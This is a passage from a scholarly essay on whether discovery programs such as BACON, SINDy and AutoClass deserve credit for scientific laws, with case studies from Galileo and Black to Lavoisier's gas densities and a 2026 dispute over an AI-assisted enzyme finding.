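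Their algorithm, SINDy, works from a list of candidate terms that people give it. Here the list contained a constant and the combinations of height x and velocity v up to the third power, such as x², xv and v³. SINDy finds the weighted sum of these terms that best matches the ball's acceleration, discards the terms with small weights, and repeats the process with the rest.

The set-up already contained some physics. De Silva and colleagues required an equation for acceleration, reasoning that even the simplest model of a falling object involves it. Otherwise they tried to take the position of scientists centuries ago, so they kept height on the list even though they knew it should not matter.

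When SINDy treated each ball separately, most of its equations included a spurious term for height. Two had only a constant, with nothing for air resistance. The researchers then added an assumption, that the equations for all the balls must contain the same terms, though the weights could differ. This removed the spurious terms and left a constant and a term in v. Five of the ten balls had these equations for acceleration:

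| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Baseball | −8.51 + 0.14v | −7.56 + 0.14v |
| Tennis ball | −9.08 − 0.13v | −8.64 − 0.12v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |
| Whiffle ball 2 | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |

A falling ball has a negative velocity, so a minus sign before the v term means that the air slows the ball down. The whiffle ball's equations make sense in this respect, but the baseball's and the basketball's wrongly imply that the air pushes the ball downwards, and harder the faster it falls. According to the equation for the basketball's first drop, its acceleration was 6.71 at the start and 9.71 when it was falling at 20 metres per second.

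Across all twenty drops, the constants ranged from 6.71 to 9.81. Someone who suspected they all estimated one number could have averaged them, but would have got 8.35 from the first set of drops and 8.65 from the second, both more than 10 per cent too low.

A single constant did not emerge for two reasons. The air affected some balls much more than others, and calculating velocities and accelerations from the heights magnified the errors in a shaky, coarse video. For several balls, the effect of the air was not much larger than the likely error, so SINDy could not even get its sign right. When de Silva and colleagues removed both problems by simulating falls with constant acceleration and no errors, SINDy recovered the equation almost perfectly. BACON's table for a falling body was similarly clean.

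Better measurements alone would not have singled out Galileo's law. The researchers fitted several kinds of equation to each drop and used them to predict where the same ball would be 2.8 seconds into its other drop. Constant acceleration with a term for air resistance generally predicted much better than constant acceleration alone. A program that selects whichever equation predicts best will therefore correctly reject Galileo's law for these balls. To prefer the law anyway, one has to treat the air as interference rather than part of what the law should describe.

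De Silva and colleagues say machine learning would produce an Aristotelian theory from such data, in which the speed of a falling body depends on its mass. Their results do not quite show this. SINDy's list of candidate terms contained neither mass nor density, so it could not have found a law about them. The denser balls did tend to fall faster, but the basketballs kept up with the golf ball, which was about fourteen times as dense.

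Discussing the experiment in Daily Philosophy's *More Aristotle than Galileo?*, Catherine Greene concludes that finding a law often depends on knowing which data to leave out. Dropping cannonballs rather than feathers seems obvious to us only because we already think of air resistance as a nuisance. Galileo had a reason besides measurements to expect equal speeds. If heavy bodies fall faster, a light weight tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the pair is heavier than either weight and so should fall faster than both. He also rolled balls down ramps, which slowed the descent and reduced the effect of the air. De Silva and colleagues point out that designing such an experiment requires already having some idea which factors are worth controlling.

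For falling bodies, the first and third premises are well supported. The experiment is weaker evidence that people and programs differ. A person with only these twenty film clips would probably not have found the law either, and SINDy had no way to obtain data from a ramp.

### Was the model the hard part?

The fourth premise does not follow from the third. People may need a model to choose their variables even if the model is easy to find. Black, for example, needed the idea of measuring temperature, but that idea was already widely known.

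The two premises are also about different people. BACON's builders knew that distance and period belong in the same table because they had learned Kepler's law, and learning it is easy. If arriving at the model was hard, it was hard for Kepler and Copernicus. The fourth premise therefore needs its own historical evidence, which differs from law to law.

Qin and Simon's experiment gives the premise some support for Kepler's third law, because some participants found the formula from the two columns alone. The history of Ohm's law also suggests that the search was the easy part. Bradshaw and colleagues, who built BACON, recount that the battery, invented around 1800, turned electricity from a momentary spark into a continuous current, and that Ampère devised an instrument for measuring the current in about 1820. They concede that once Ohm had also chosen to vary the length of the wire, finding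 the law was straightforward. But their account gives much of the credit to instruments, which are neither an idealised model nor a search.

Another of their examples goes the other way. In 1884 Johann Balmer, who taught geometry at a Swiss school, attended a lecture that mentioned the four known lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. He found that their wavelengths fit the formula 364.5 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres, with n equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6, and correctly predicted further lines. No theory explained the formula until Niels Bohr produced one some thirty years later. Balmer had his variable ready-made and no model of the atom, so the hard part for him was the formula. (He did have to number the lines, and to start at 3, which one could call a representational choice that he made during the search.)

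Black's law shows why it can be impossible to say which part of a discovery was hard. If the heat in a body is its temperature T multiplied by its capacity for heat C, and mixing two bodies changes neither the total heat nor the total capacity, then C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ = (C₁ + C₂)T, where the T on the right is the final temperature. Dividing both sides by C₁ + C₂ gives the law. Experiments then need only show how C varies from one substance to another. Bradshaw and colleagues admit that these assumptions leave almost no search to do and make the law look so obvious that it is hard to see why able scientists struggled with it.

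BACON also found the law without these assumptions, by searching longer, so their usefulness does not settle the question in the critics' favor. The more of the model one has, the less searching remains. How hard each part was for Black depends on how much he relied on the model and how much on searching. Bradshaw and colleagues say the historical evidence does not make this clear, but they suspect he used some of each.

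### Does the argument prove too much?

Taken literally, the fifth premise would mean that almost nobody has made a discovery. Kepler took the Sun-centred system from Copernicus and his data from Brahe, Ohm relied on Ampère, and Black, as BACON's defenders point out, worked from inherited figures. Goodman's solution to his own puzzle was that we are justified in expecting future emeralds to be green rather than grue because people have long made predictions with "green" and never with "grue". On that account, scientists in general inherit their predicates, much as a program inherits its columns.

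Chalmers and colleagues face the same difficulty with Copycat, the program they offer as an improvement on BACON. Copycat solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" It builds its representations while it looks for an analogy, using small pieces of code called codelets. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, notes the potential criticism that the designer wrote the codelets in advance. If hand-coded representations disqualify BACON, it is not clear why hand-coded procedures for building them should be acceptable.

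The critics can avoid this problem by weakening the fifth premise. They could allow a discoverer to inherit concepts, as long as the discoverer can change the description of a phenomenon when that description stops working. Black did this when he distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its temperature, and Galileo did when he treated a ball on a ramp as a case of falling. BACON.4 can do this only in a small way, by attaching a number to a label.

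The weaker premise still counts against BACON, but it makes the question of who supplied the columns matter less than whether the program could have replaced them. A program that could replace them might earn credit even if its first columns came from a textbook.

### Simon's answers

Simon and his colleagues conceded more than the tone of the debate suggests. Bradshaw and colleagues limited their main claims to how scientists get from data to laws, and described generating data and inventing instruments as other important parts of discovery. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, reports a similar concession in Simon's later work with Kulkarni. Simon explained there that the BACON programs had not dealt with where data come from, and presented the work on Krebs as an attempt to fill that gap.

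This modesty is hard to reconcile with Bradshaw and colleagues' conclusion that a program can reach discoveries of the first magnitude "using only data-driven induction processes, unaided by theoretical concepts". A table with a column for temperature already contains a theoretical concept, and by their own account Black's predecessors had not properly distinguished it from the quantity of heat. The critics are right to reject that conclusion, but the narrower claim that a program can get from a given table to a law still holds.

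Simon's more ambitious answer was that choosing a representation is problem solving too. He had written in 1987 that scientists must choose a representation before or while they work out a model. A few years later, in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, he described discovery as a search through several spaces, one of which contains possible representations of the problem. He added that major discoveries often have to wait until someone finds a good representation, such as differential equations. If he was right, the fourth premise could be true of many discoveries, and programs might still be able to do the hard part.

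Simon had little evidence for this at the time. Recalling how he had explained the frequencies of words in a book, he said that an image of water flowing down through a series of pools had played a large role, but admitted that he had not accounted for how he came to think of it. He also could not trace the origin of a later image of heat spreading through the rooms of a building, which had helped him analyse systems with many loosely connected parts. In *Machine discovery* (1995), he still described the search for new representations and concepts as a relatively new area of research.

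If the critics are right on every point, the credit goes to Kepler and those whose ideas he used, not to the people who entered the data. Simon and his colleagues chose distance and period for BACON, but their role was closer to that of a teacher setting an exercise, and nobody would say that they discovered Kepler's third law.

Alai reaches the same verdict more quickly by arguing that finding something already known is not a discovery. But that rule would also deny credit to a program that rediscovered a law after choosing all of its own variables. It bases credit on who came first, which is no reason to think that choosing the variables matters more than finding the law.

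## The case for dividing the credit

Some writers think credit for a discovery should be divided, because a discovery has several stages and different people or programs can carry them out. They think BACON's defenders and critics are both mistaken to look for a single discoverer. To them, "Who discovered Kepler's third law?" is like "Who made this film?", and the informative answer is a list. For the original discovery in 1619, the list includes Copernicus, Brahe and Kepler. For BACON's rediscovery, Simon's group chose the two columns, the program found the exponents, and a reader recognised the result. On this view, once the list is complete, there is no further fact about who "really" made the discovery, though people can still disagree about which contributions matter most.

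### What people do around a program

Langley came to this view after two decades of work on discovery programs. In *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* he reviewed seven new scientific results that researchers had obtained with the help of programs and published, and described what people did for each. People can influence a program by formulating the problem, choosing the representation, preparing the data, adjusting the algorithm and interpreting the output. Langley thought that giving such help was the best way to use the software, though earlier writers had treated it as a weakness.

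One of the seven results came from AutoClass, the program that sorted stars by their infrared spectra. Its data came from a satellite that had recorded how brightly each of 5,425 sources shone in a series of wavelength bands, or channels. AutoClass describes a class by a typical intensity and a typical spread for every channel. The probability that a spectrum with intensities x₁, x₂, … belongs to class j is proportional to

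π_j × p_j(x₁) × p_j(x₂) × …

where π_j is the share of all spectra that belong to the class, and p_j(x₁) measures how well the first intensity fits the class. The program starts from a random guess, calculates these probabilities for every spectrum, uses them to update the descriptions of the classes, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. It does this from many starting points and keeps the best result. More classes always allow a closer fit, up to the useless extreme of one class per spectrum, so the program accepts extra classes only if they improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

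In *Bayesian Classification (AutoClass)*, Cheeseman and Stutz are unusually frank about the human work around this search. They chose to treat the channels as independent within a class, which is why the formula multiplies the terms. They knew this was wrong, because neighbouring channels tend to rise and fall together, but they saw no obvious way to include the correlation.

The first runs gave poor classes because of problems in the data. Someone had scaled all the spectra to the same peak height, so an error at the peak distorted every other value. Suppose a spectrum has a hundred channels with a true intensity of 10, and one is recorded as 12 by mistake. Scaling by the peak makes the other 99 values a sixth too low. Cheeseman and Stutz instead rescaled the spectra to have the same total area, which would make those values only 0.2 per cent too low. They also found that the astronomers,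 trying to be helpful, had given them only the brightest spectra from part of the sky.

With better data, AutoClass found 77 classes, including fine distinctions that astronomers had not known about. By looking up which classes contained the few known carbon stars, the researchers tripled the number of known or suspected ones. Some classes also had excess energy at the blue end of the spectrum, with no plausible physical cause. The researchers eventually traced this to the satellite's calibration. Nobody had updated the software when the mission switched to a much cooler reference star.

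The program found the classes, but people had to work out whether a strange class was a new kind of star or a mistake. In 1989 Cheeseman, Stutz and five colleagues described the classes in *Automatic classification of spectra from the Infrared Astronomical Satellite (IRAS)* as "discovered automatically" by the program. Cheeseman and Stutz later attributed new knowledge to the interaction between experts and the program. Both descriptions are defensible, since the first is about the search and the second about the whole project.

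The stages also do not always come in order. In this case, the program's output exposed errors in its input, so people went back and prepared the data again. This makes the credit harder to divide, but Cheeseman and Stutz's account shows that it can be done if someone records who noticed what.

Valdes-Perez (1995), in *Some Recent Human-Computer Discoveries in Science and What Accounts for Them*, looked for a common pattern in several joint discoveries in biology, chemistry and physics. He concluded that in each case the researchers had represented the task in a new way, so the program searched a different space from those in earlier work. The representation did not have to be new to science and could borrow pieces from other fields. This gives some support to the critics' premise that the representation is the hard part, but a pattern among successes does not show that a new representation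 is enough to produce a discovery.

The advice to keep people involved was slow to take hold. In the opening chapter of *Computational Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (2007), the editors Džeroski and Todorovski, writing with Langley, call for more interactive systems and remark that few scientists want computers to replace them. They admit, however, that no chapter in the book is about an interactive system.

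### Who sets the goal and narrows the search

Laboratory robots seem to need less help, since some of them choose and run their own experiments. In *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020) examined fourteen prominent examples of automated or computer-assisted discovery, mostly in chemistry and drug research. They asked how broad the goal was, how tightly people had restricted the search, and how much better the system did than testing every candidate.

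In most of the projects, an expert had defined a single number for the algorithm to improve, such as the yield of a reaction. Nobody could ask a system to find "a good therapeutic" or "an interesting material". People had usually narrowed the search as well. Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes, worked with 15 gene deletions. Another system searched 270 candidates for molecules that block certain enzymes. In both cases, testing every option would have been affordable, so the system could save work but could not reach an answer that exhaustive testing would have missed.

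Whoever restricts a search assumes that the restricted space contains a good answer. If none of the 270 molecules had worked, no choice of experiments would have helped. One of the fourteen projects searched the whole space of possible molecules, but it relied on another model's predictions of which ones would be active. Its builders had to assume that those predictions would hold for molecules unlike any in that model's training data.

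Coley and colleagues give the systems most credit for choosing experiments. Some needed two to ten times fewer experiments than an exhaustive search, and others hundreds of times fewer. Experts who studied the results afterwards usually drew the general conclusions, although Adam was an exception. Coley and colleagues wrote that even the best automated systems, though very useful laboratory assistants, had arguably "yet to 'discover'".

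That was in 2020, before scientists could give a language model a goal in ordinary words. A system that accepts a vague goal takes over some of the work of formulating the problem, and one that proposes its own variables would take over some of the work of choosing a representation. In both cases, dividing the credit would still require working out who did what.

### Krebs, Henseleit and KEKADA

More people may also deserve credit than first appears. Kulkarni and Simon drew on laboratory notebooks for KEKADA, their model of Hans Krebs's work, but Downes objects that these notebooks record the work of two people.

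Krebs's discovery was the ornithine cycle, the series of reactions by which the liver turns ammonia into urea. For much of the project his assistant, Kurt Henseleit, did all the experiments and wrote all the laboratory notes, while Krebs worked on theory and on other projects. KEKADA represents the whole investigation as one scientist's reasoning. Downes grants that Krebs might have managed alone, but points out that Kulkarni and Simon set out to explain the discovery that actually took place. (Biochemists often call the result the Krebs–Henseleit cycle.)

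Downes also doubts that notebooks reveal anyone's thought processes. Psychologists ask people to report their thoughts during a task or immediately after it, with instructions about what to recall. Scientists write their notes at the end of a day or a week, for other purposes. The physicist Robert Millikan's notebooks contain columns of figures and remarks such as "beautiful, publish this". One could use such material equally well to reconstruct how a laboratory worked together or how one person thought.

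This is a good objection to KEKADA as a historical account, but it does not show that programs cannot model discovery. Downes accepts that a program could represent two problem solvers and combine their results. He notes that Simon's earlier research on organisations was neutral between studying individuals and groups, and suggests that Simon could have treated discoveries as products of organisations. The objection also has little force against the claim that a program's rules are sufficient to get from a table of data to a law, since that claim is not about anyone's mind.

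Downes proposes a different use for the programs. The philosopher Clark Glymour coined the term "android epistemology" for the study of how machines ought to reason, and he rejected the requirement that a machine use the same algorithm as a person doing the same task. Downes thinks Simon's programs belong to this project, whether or not Simon intended it. On this reading, BACON's ratio rule is advice to the designers of discovery programs, and we should judge it by the quality of the resulting science, regardless of whether Kepler ever divided one column by another.

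Simon had hoped that the programs would also yield norms for scientists, whom he considered rational when they use the best available heuristics to narrow their search. Downes replies that such norms do not help a group decide how to share its work, or a biologist decide whether to switch from studying cells to studying their chemistry. This objection seems fair for the programs of the time, although advice about searching could be useful to a scientist even if it covers only part of the job.

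Treating the programs as android epistemology has a price, which is that a rediscovery then tells us rather little about the original discovery.

### Discovery as a status

Downes takes part of his case from the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, who argued in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981) that a discovery cannot be separated from its acceptance by a community. According to Brannigan, Columbus's discovery of America stood out because of the preparation for the voyage and the recognition it received from his royal sponsors. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, published in 1866, became a significant discovery only around 1900, when biology had developed enough for others to see what they meant.

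Džeroski and Todorovski's opening chapter takes almost the opposite position, defining a discovery as a change in what an individual knows. The result has to be new only to that person, given the observations and background knowledge available. By this definition, Mendel made his discovery in his garden, and two scientists can make the same discovery years apart. A program that repeats an old discovery can also still teach us something about how discovery works.

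The two views disagree about one of AutoClass's results. Cheeseman and Stutz also ran the program on the boundaries of introns, stretches of DNA that a cell cuts out of the message before making a protein. Biologists had assumed that human introns were all of one general type. The program found three classes, which differed in their most common chemical letters, and the researchers then found the same classes in mice. They never published this, and wrote that "these discoveries remain unknown to the molecular biology community", but if Brannigan is right, they should not yet have called them discoveries.

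Finding something and being recognized for it seem to be different achievements. Mendel's ratios were in his paper for 34 years before most biologists took an interest in 1900, and the ratios had not changed in that time. But Brannigan is right that "discoverer" is partly a title, and a program's competence does not entitle it to one, since nobody would have renamed Kepler's law even if BACON had searched perfectly.

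In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak used BACON to attack the strong programme, a school of sociology that explained the content of scientific beliefs, including true ones, by social causes. In "Scientific Discovery by Computer as Empirical Refutation of the Strong Programme", published in *Social Studies of Science*, he argued that social causes could not be necessary, because BACON had no social life, interests or career yet arrived at the same laws as great scientists. The journal published a series of replies, including one from Brannigan, who defended the view that discovery is a matter of attribution.

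Slezak's argument works for the search, since getting from D and P to D³/P² requires nothing about seventeenth-century society. The argument fails for the earlier stages, because the table of D and P values came from people who had learned from their teachers which quantities belong together. To refute the sociologists completely, Slezak would have needed a program that derived the law from the night sky without such a table.

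### Removing one contribution at a time

Dividing the credit requires knowing what each contribution did. One way to find out is to remove or scramble a single human contribution, leave everything else unchanged, and run the program again. If the program still reaches the same result, the result did not depend on that contribution.

In the Ohm's law run, BACON stored a number for each wire and found that battery B's currents were always 1.1444 times those numbers. If someone swaps the labels X and Y in the readings for battery B only, the three ratios become 1.6052, 0.8158 and 1.1444, and the constant disappears. All nine currents are still in the table, so the program must have relied on people to tell it which wire was which. If someone swaps the two labels throughout the table, the law still holds, so the names themselves contributed nothing.

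Researchers have already carried out several tests of this kind, mostly for other reasons:

| Program and task | Human contribution | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| BACON.5, Black's law | Assumption that the law has the same form for both liquids | Finds the law after a longer search |
| BACON, Black's law | Decision to vary the temperatures before the amounts | Gets stuck |
| SINDy, falling balls | Assumption that all the balls' equations contain the same terms | Adds a spurious term for height to most equations |
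| AutoClass, star spectra | Scaling by area instead of by peak height | Finds poor classes |
| AutoClass, introns | Removal of near-duplicate sequences | Finds many classes that merely reflect copied genes |

The last row shows that somebody has to decide what counts as the result. AutoClass found real classes in the intron data both times, but biologists already knew that genes get copied, so the first set was of no interest. The test also depends on what replaces the missing contribution. A program given the planets' colours instead of their distances will fail, while one given their speeds may do quite well.

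A more serious limit is that several contributions may each be necessary. AutoClass found poor classes until the spectra were rescaled, and astronomers sorting the spectra by eye had missed the fine distinctions that AutoClass found. Because the result depended on both contributions, we cannot use the test to give one of them, say, 70 per cent of the credit. The test also fails when either of two contributions would have been enough, because removing either one alone leaves the result unchanged, so both look worthless.

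In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result that is now standard in game theory. We imagine the contributors joining in every possible order, note how much each one adds on joining, and average those amounts for each contributor. If a discovery needs both A and B, whoever joins second adds everything, so each gets half the credit. They also get half each if either would have been enough, because whoever joins first then adds everything. The rule therefore divides the credit the same way in two very different situations. When every contribution is necessary, it also gives as much credit for typing in the data as for finding the law.

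The removal test is therefore better for identifying who deserves some credit than for ranking them. To rank them, it helps to ask how easily someone else could have made the same contribution at the time. Many people could have typed in Kepler's figures, and some of Qin and Simon's participants found his formula, but far fewer people could have produced Brahe's measurements.

### The enzyme dispute of 2026

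A recent dispute shows why these distinctions matter outside the history of science. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced that its biology laboratory had used AI agents to find an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses, as Hunt reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic described it as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, and scientists then tested the findings in the laboratory. In early October the system's function was still unknown.

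Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the AI had made the discovery independently. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he told Hunt that the AI's result was "essentially the same finding" as theirs. The researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022, but they had not published the work. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

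The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's reply is about whether information leaked from Copenhagen to the agents. If accurate, it rules out the most damaging explanation for the match. But it does not address Mestre's suspicion, because Anthropic's staff could have steered the agents without having seen the Copenhagen work, by choosing the sequences, describing what would count as interesting, or picking one candidate out of a long list.

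Anthropic could test this by rerunning the search on sequences that nobody had selected for the purpose, with a more general instruction, such as to look for anything unusual in viral DNA. If the agents still ranked the same system near the top, they would deserve credit for noticing it. If they found it only when the instruction described that kind of enzyme, much of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the instruction. The company could also rule out a leak by using a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first shared its work.

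None of these reruns could show who found the system first. If the Copenhagen researchers' account of their work is right, they did, even if the agents later found it entirely on their own.

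## Lavoisier's density constant: found or supplied?

Gases are hard to weigh. When 100 grains of iron burn, they take up about 35 grains of oxygen, which is less than two grams, and any vessel that can hold that much gas weighs far more than the gas. Lavoisier often needed such weights, because his account of burning depended on whether the weight a metal gains equals the weight the air loses. He usually got them by measuring the volume of the gas and multiplying it by a density constant, the fixed ratio of weight to volume for one substance at a stated temperature and pressure.

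A program like BACON can find this constant with a single division if it has a column of weights and a column of volumes. Because the search is so short, it is easy to see how much the program needed before it could start.

### Turning volumes into weights

Lavoisier, in *Elements of Chemistry*, the English translation of his *Traité élémentaire de chimie* (1789), gives densities in French grains per cubic inch. They hold for a gas at 10 degrees on Réaumur's thermometer, which is 12.5 °C, under a pressure of 28 French inches of mercury. Three of the densities below are his own, and the one for hydrogen follows from his statement that 416 cubic inches weighed 15 grains. (Azotic gas is nitrogen, and carbonic acid gas is carbon dioxide.)

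| Gas | Grains per cubic inch | The same in grams per litre | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| Azotic gas | 0.4444 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Carbonic acid gas | 0.695 | 1.86 | 1.89 |
| Hydrogen | 0.036 | 0.097 | 0.086 |

To measure a gas's density, Lavoisier pumped the air out of a glass balloon that held about half a cubic foot, weighed the balloon, let in the gas and weighed it again. By his figures, half a cubic foot of oxygen weighs 432 grains, so an error of one grain hardly affects the density. The same volume of hydrogen weighs only 31 grains, so the same error changes the density by 3 per cent.

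Lavoisier used the constant to convert volumes of gas into weights. When he burned 100 grains of iron in oxygen, the product weighed 135 or 136 grains. The reaction used up 70 cubic inches of gas, which at half a grain per cubic inch weighed 35 grains. He measured the iron's weight gain with a balance and calculated the weight of the gas from its volume and the constant, so their agreement is a check on both. However, he adds that the weights match if the experimenter has taken proper care, which makes it easy to blame a poor match on carelessness.

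He relied on the constant more heavily with phosphorus. About 45 grains of phosphorus absorbed 138.75 cubic inches of oxygen, or 69.375 grains, and turned into white flakes that he could not collect and weigh. He concluded that the flakes must weigh 114.375 grains, since nothing with weight could have escaped through the glass. That figure is too precise, because he allowed for an error of a grain or two in the phosphorus. He then repeated the experiment in a larger vessel that he could weigh before and after. The flakes weighed as much as the phosphorus and oxygen together, which he said "was easily determinable a priori".

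He also used the constants to convert weights into volumes, and at least one of these calculations was wrong. The book states that burning a pound of charcoal produces 34,242 cubic inches of carbonic acid gas, but dividing the weight it gives for that gas by 0.695 yields about 47,400. The printed figure is close to the result of dividing the weight of the oxygen instead, so someone probably divided the wrong weight. That mistake would be possible only if the volume was calculated rather than measured directly.

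### Weighing water's ingredients

Lavoisier's best-known balance is the one for water, which most chemists until then had regarded as an element. His early version was rough. Giunta's *Water is not an element* translates a report of the paper Lavoisier read to the French Academy of Sciences in November 1783. He and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had burned about 30 pintes of hydrogen in 15 to 18 pintes of oxygen (a pinte is a little less than a litre) and collected about 360 grains of water. According to the report, this was fairly close to the weight of the two gases. But using the densities from Lavoisier's later book, the gases weighed between 412 and 484 grains, so about an eighth to a quarter of the weight is missing. Some water may have escaped collection, and Giunta notes that the report gives no temperature for the hydrogen.

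Lavoisier did much better with Jean-Baptiste Meusnier, a military engineer. Fournier (2017), in *Meusnier de Laplace (1754-1793), officer of the Engineer Corps, Lavoisier’s partner*, thinks the fame of Meusnier's collaborators has hidden how much Meusnier contributed to designing and running the water experiments. Lavoisier credits him with several parts of the gazometer, the machine that measured the gases.

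The gazometer was a copper jar, open at the bottom, that hung in a tank of water from one end of a balance beam. As gas flowed out, the jar sank and tilted the beam, and a pointer showed the tilt to a hundredth of a degree. Lavoisier found the volume of gas each degree represented by filling bottles of known capacity from the jar. But as the jar sank, the water supported more of its weight, so it pressed less on the gas inside. Without a correction, the gas would have become less dense during the experiment, and a cubic inch would have weighed less at the end than at the start. To compensate, Meusnier fixed an upright rod to the middle of the beam, with a box of lead on it that leaned towards the jar as the jar sank. He also added a pair of glass tubes that showed the pressure inside. The gazometer's mechanism therefore did much to keep the weight of the gas proportional to its volume.

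The two men used this apparatus in front of a committee of the Academy and found that 85 parts of oxygen by weight and 15 of hydrogen make 100 parts of water. Lavoisier thought these figures could not be wrong by more than one part in two hundred. The modern proportions are 88.8 to 11.2.

Lavoisier had also decomposed water by passing steam over 274 grains of red-hot iron. The water lost 100 grains, the iron gained 85, and 416 cubic inches of hydrogen came off, which he put at 15 grains, so the weights balanced exactly. But his density for hydrogen was about an eighth too high. With the modern value, the hydrogen weighs only 13.3 grains, which leaves the balance almost two grains short. An exact balance is therefore weaker evidence for the density constant than it seems, because an error in the constant can hide an error elsewhere.

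### What the constant took for granted

Before anyone could assign oxygen a density, they had to regard it as a substance. Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016), in *Air and Water*, call distinguishing kinds of air a major achievement of the chemistry of the time. If every gas had been common air in a better or worse condition, chemists would have had no reason to expect a few fixed densities rather than a continuous range. Many chemists named the gases after the phlogiston they supposedly contained or lacked, so they could agree on which gas was in a jar while disagreeing about its composition. Joseph Priestley, who discovered several gases, told them apart partly by density, and partly by whether they dissolved, burned, supported breathing or reacted with other gases. So density helped to establish the labels as well as depending on them.

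The samples also had to be pure and dry. Henry Cavendish, a British experimenter known for his exact work on gases, washed his samples with lime water to remove carbon dioxide before he mixed them. For the same reason, Lavoisier left the gases for his water experiment in long contact with potash solution. He then passed them through salts that attract moisture. He cites Saussure's measurement that a cubic foot of common air can hold 12 grains of dissolved water. A cubic foot of oxygen weighs 864 grains, but a cubic foot of hydrogen weighs only 62, so that much water would distort hydrogen's measured density far more. His instructions for measuring densities include drying the balloon, but the gas enters it from a jar standing in water. Damp gas could therefore explain why his figure for hydrogen is too high.

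A gas's volume means little unless one also states its temperature and pressure. Lavoisier's standard pressure was the average in the lower parts of Paris, and his standard temperature was that of cellars, halfway between summer and winter. To correct a volume, he multiplied it by the pressure, divided by 28, and then subtracted 1/210 for every degree above 10. In one example, 353 cubic inches of air became 337.9, and the 295 left after phosphorus had burned became 278.9, so the phosphorus had absorbed 59 cubic inches. The pressure correction is Boyle's law. The temperature correction was partly a guess, because nobody had published exact measurements of expansion for most gases, so he assumed that all except hydrogen expand like common air.

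Even the volumes read off Lavoisier's jars depended on an earlier value for the density of water. To mark a scale on a jar, he used a small bottle that held 3,733 grains of water, which he took to be 10 cubic inches because a cubic foot of water weighs 70 French pounds.

A gas can have a constant density whether or not weight is conserved in chemical reactions, but the constant is useful for balancing weights only if it is. Lavoisier also had to assume that heat weighs nothing, or almost nothing, because he thought oxygen gas was a compound of oxygen and "caloric", the matter of heat, which burning released. He was balancing weights long before he had a theory of combustion. According to the encyclopedia article *Lavoisier, Antoine-Laurent*, he was drawing up balance sheets for experiments on gypsum in early 1765, and he already hoped that the specific gravity of fluids would explain how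 substances combine.

Finally, he adjusted the results. When he passed steam over 28 grains of charcoal, he reported 100 grains of carbonic acid gas and 13.7 of hydrogen, which together exactly equal the weight of the charcoal plus the 85.7 grains of water that had disappeared. He then admitted that the hydrogen carries off a little of the charcoal, which makes it slightly heavier. He had calculated this effect and removed it from the figures, reporting them "as if this circumstance had not happened". This was reasonable in a textbook, but a program working from his published numbers would receive an idealised model of the experiment along with the data.

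### Taking the columns away

The following table applies the removal test to some of these choices. The six samples are invented, but they are consistent with Lavoisier's densities and his rule for correcting volumes. Weights are in grains, volumes in cubic inches, pressures in French inches of mercury and temperatures in degrees Réaumur.

| Gas | Weight | Pressure | Temperature | Measured volume | Corrected volume | Weight ÷ measured | Weight ÷ corrected |
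|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 50.0 | 28 | 10 | 100.0 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Oxygen | 100.0 | 27 | 20 | 217.8 | 200 | 0.459 | 0.500 |
| Oxygen | 150.0 | 29 | 5 | 282.9 | 300 | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| Azotic gas | 44.4 | 27 | 20 | 108.9 | 100 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| Azotic gas | 88.9 | 29 | 5 | 188.6 | 200 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
| Azotic gas | 133.3 | 28 | 10 | 300.0 | 300 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

Suppose a BACON-style program receives the name of the gas, the weight and the corrected volume. It takes the oxygen rows, detects that weight and volume rise together, divides the weight by the volume and gets 0.500 three times. It does the same for azotic gas and gets 0.444, which completes the search in one step for each gas.

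If the names are deleted, the ratio alternates between 0.500 and 0.444 as the samples get heavier. It does not rise or fall steadily with anything else in the table, so BACON has no further rule to apply. A loose tolerance would make the result worse. The six ratios average 0.472 and all lie within 6 per cent of that average, so a program that allowed that much variation would report a single density for all air, which would agree with the belief that there was only one kind of air.

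If we restore the names but use the measured volumes instead of the corrected ones, the ratios for oxygen become 0.500, 0.459 and 0.530. They vary by more than a strict program would allow and show no trend as the volume grows, so such a program would not find the constant here either.

A program could recover from either loss. If the names were removed but the volumes were corrected, the ratios would still fall into two tight groups, which a classification program could separate and relabel. If the names were kept but the volumes were uncorrected, a program could work out the correction if it also had the pressures and temperatures, because pressure times volume divided by weight is nearly linear in temperature for each gas. BACON.6 found essentially this relation in its run on the ideal gas law. Someone would still have to supply the barometer and thermometer readings.

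Deleting the names and the correction together causes more trouble, because the ratios for the two gases then overlap. The lowest ratio for oxygen is 0.459 and the highest for azotic gas is 0.471, so nobody could sort the rows by density alone. It would help to know that a candle burns dazzlingly in one gas (oxygen) and goes out in the other, but someone would have to think of adding a column for that.

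### The columns that BACON.4 received

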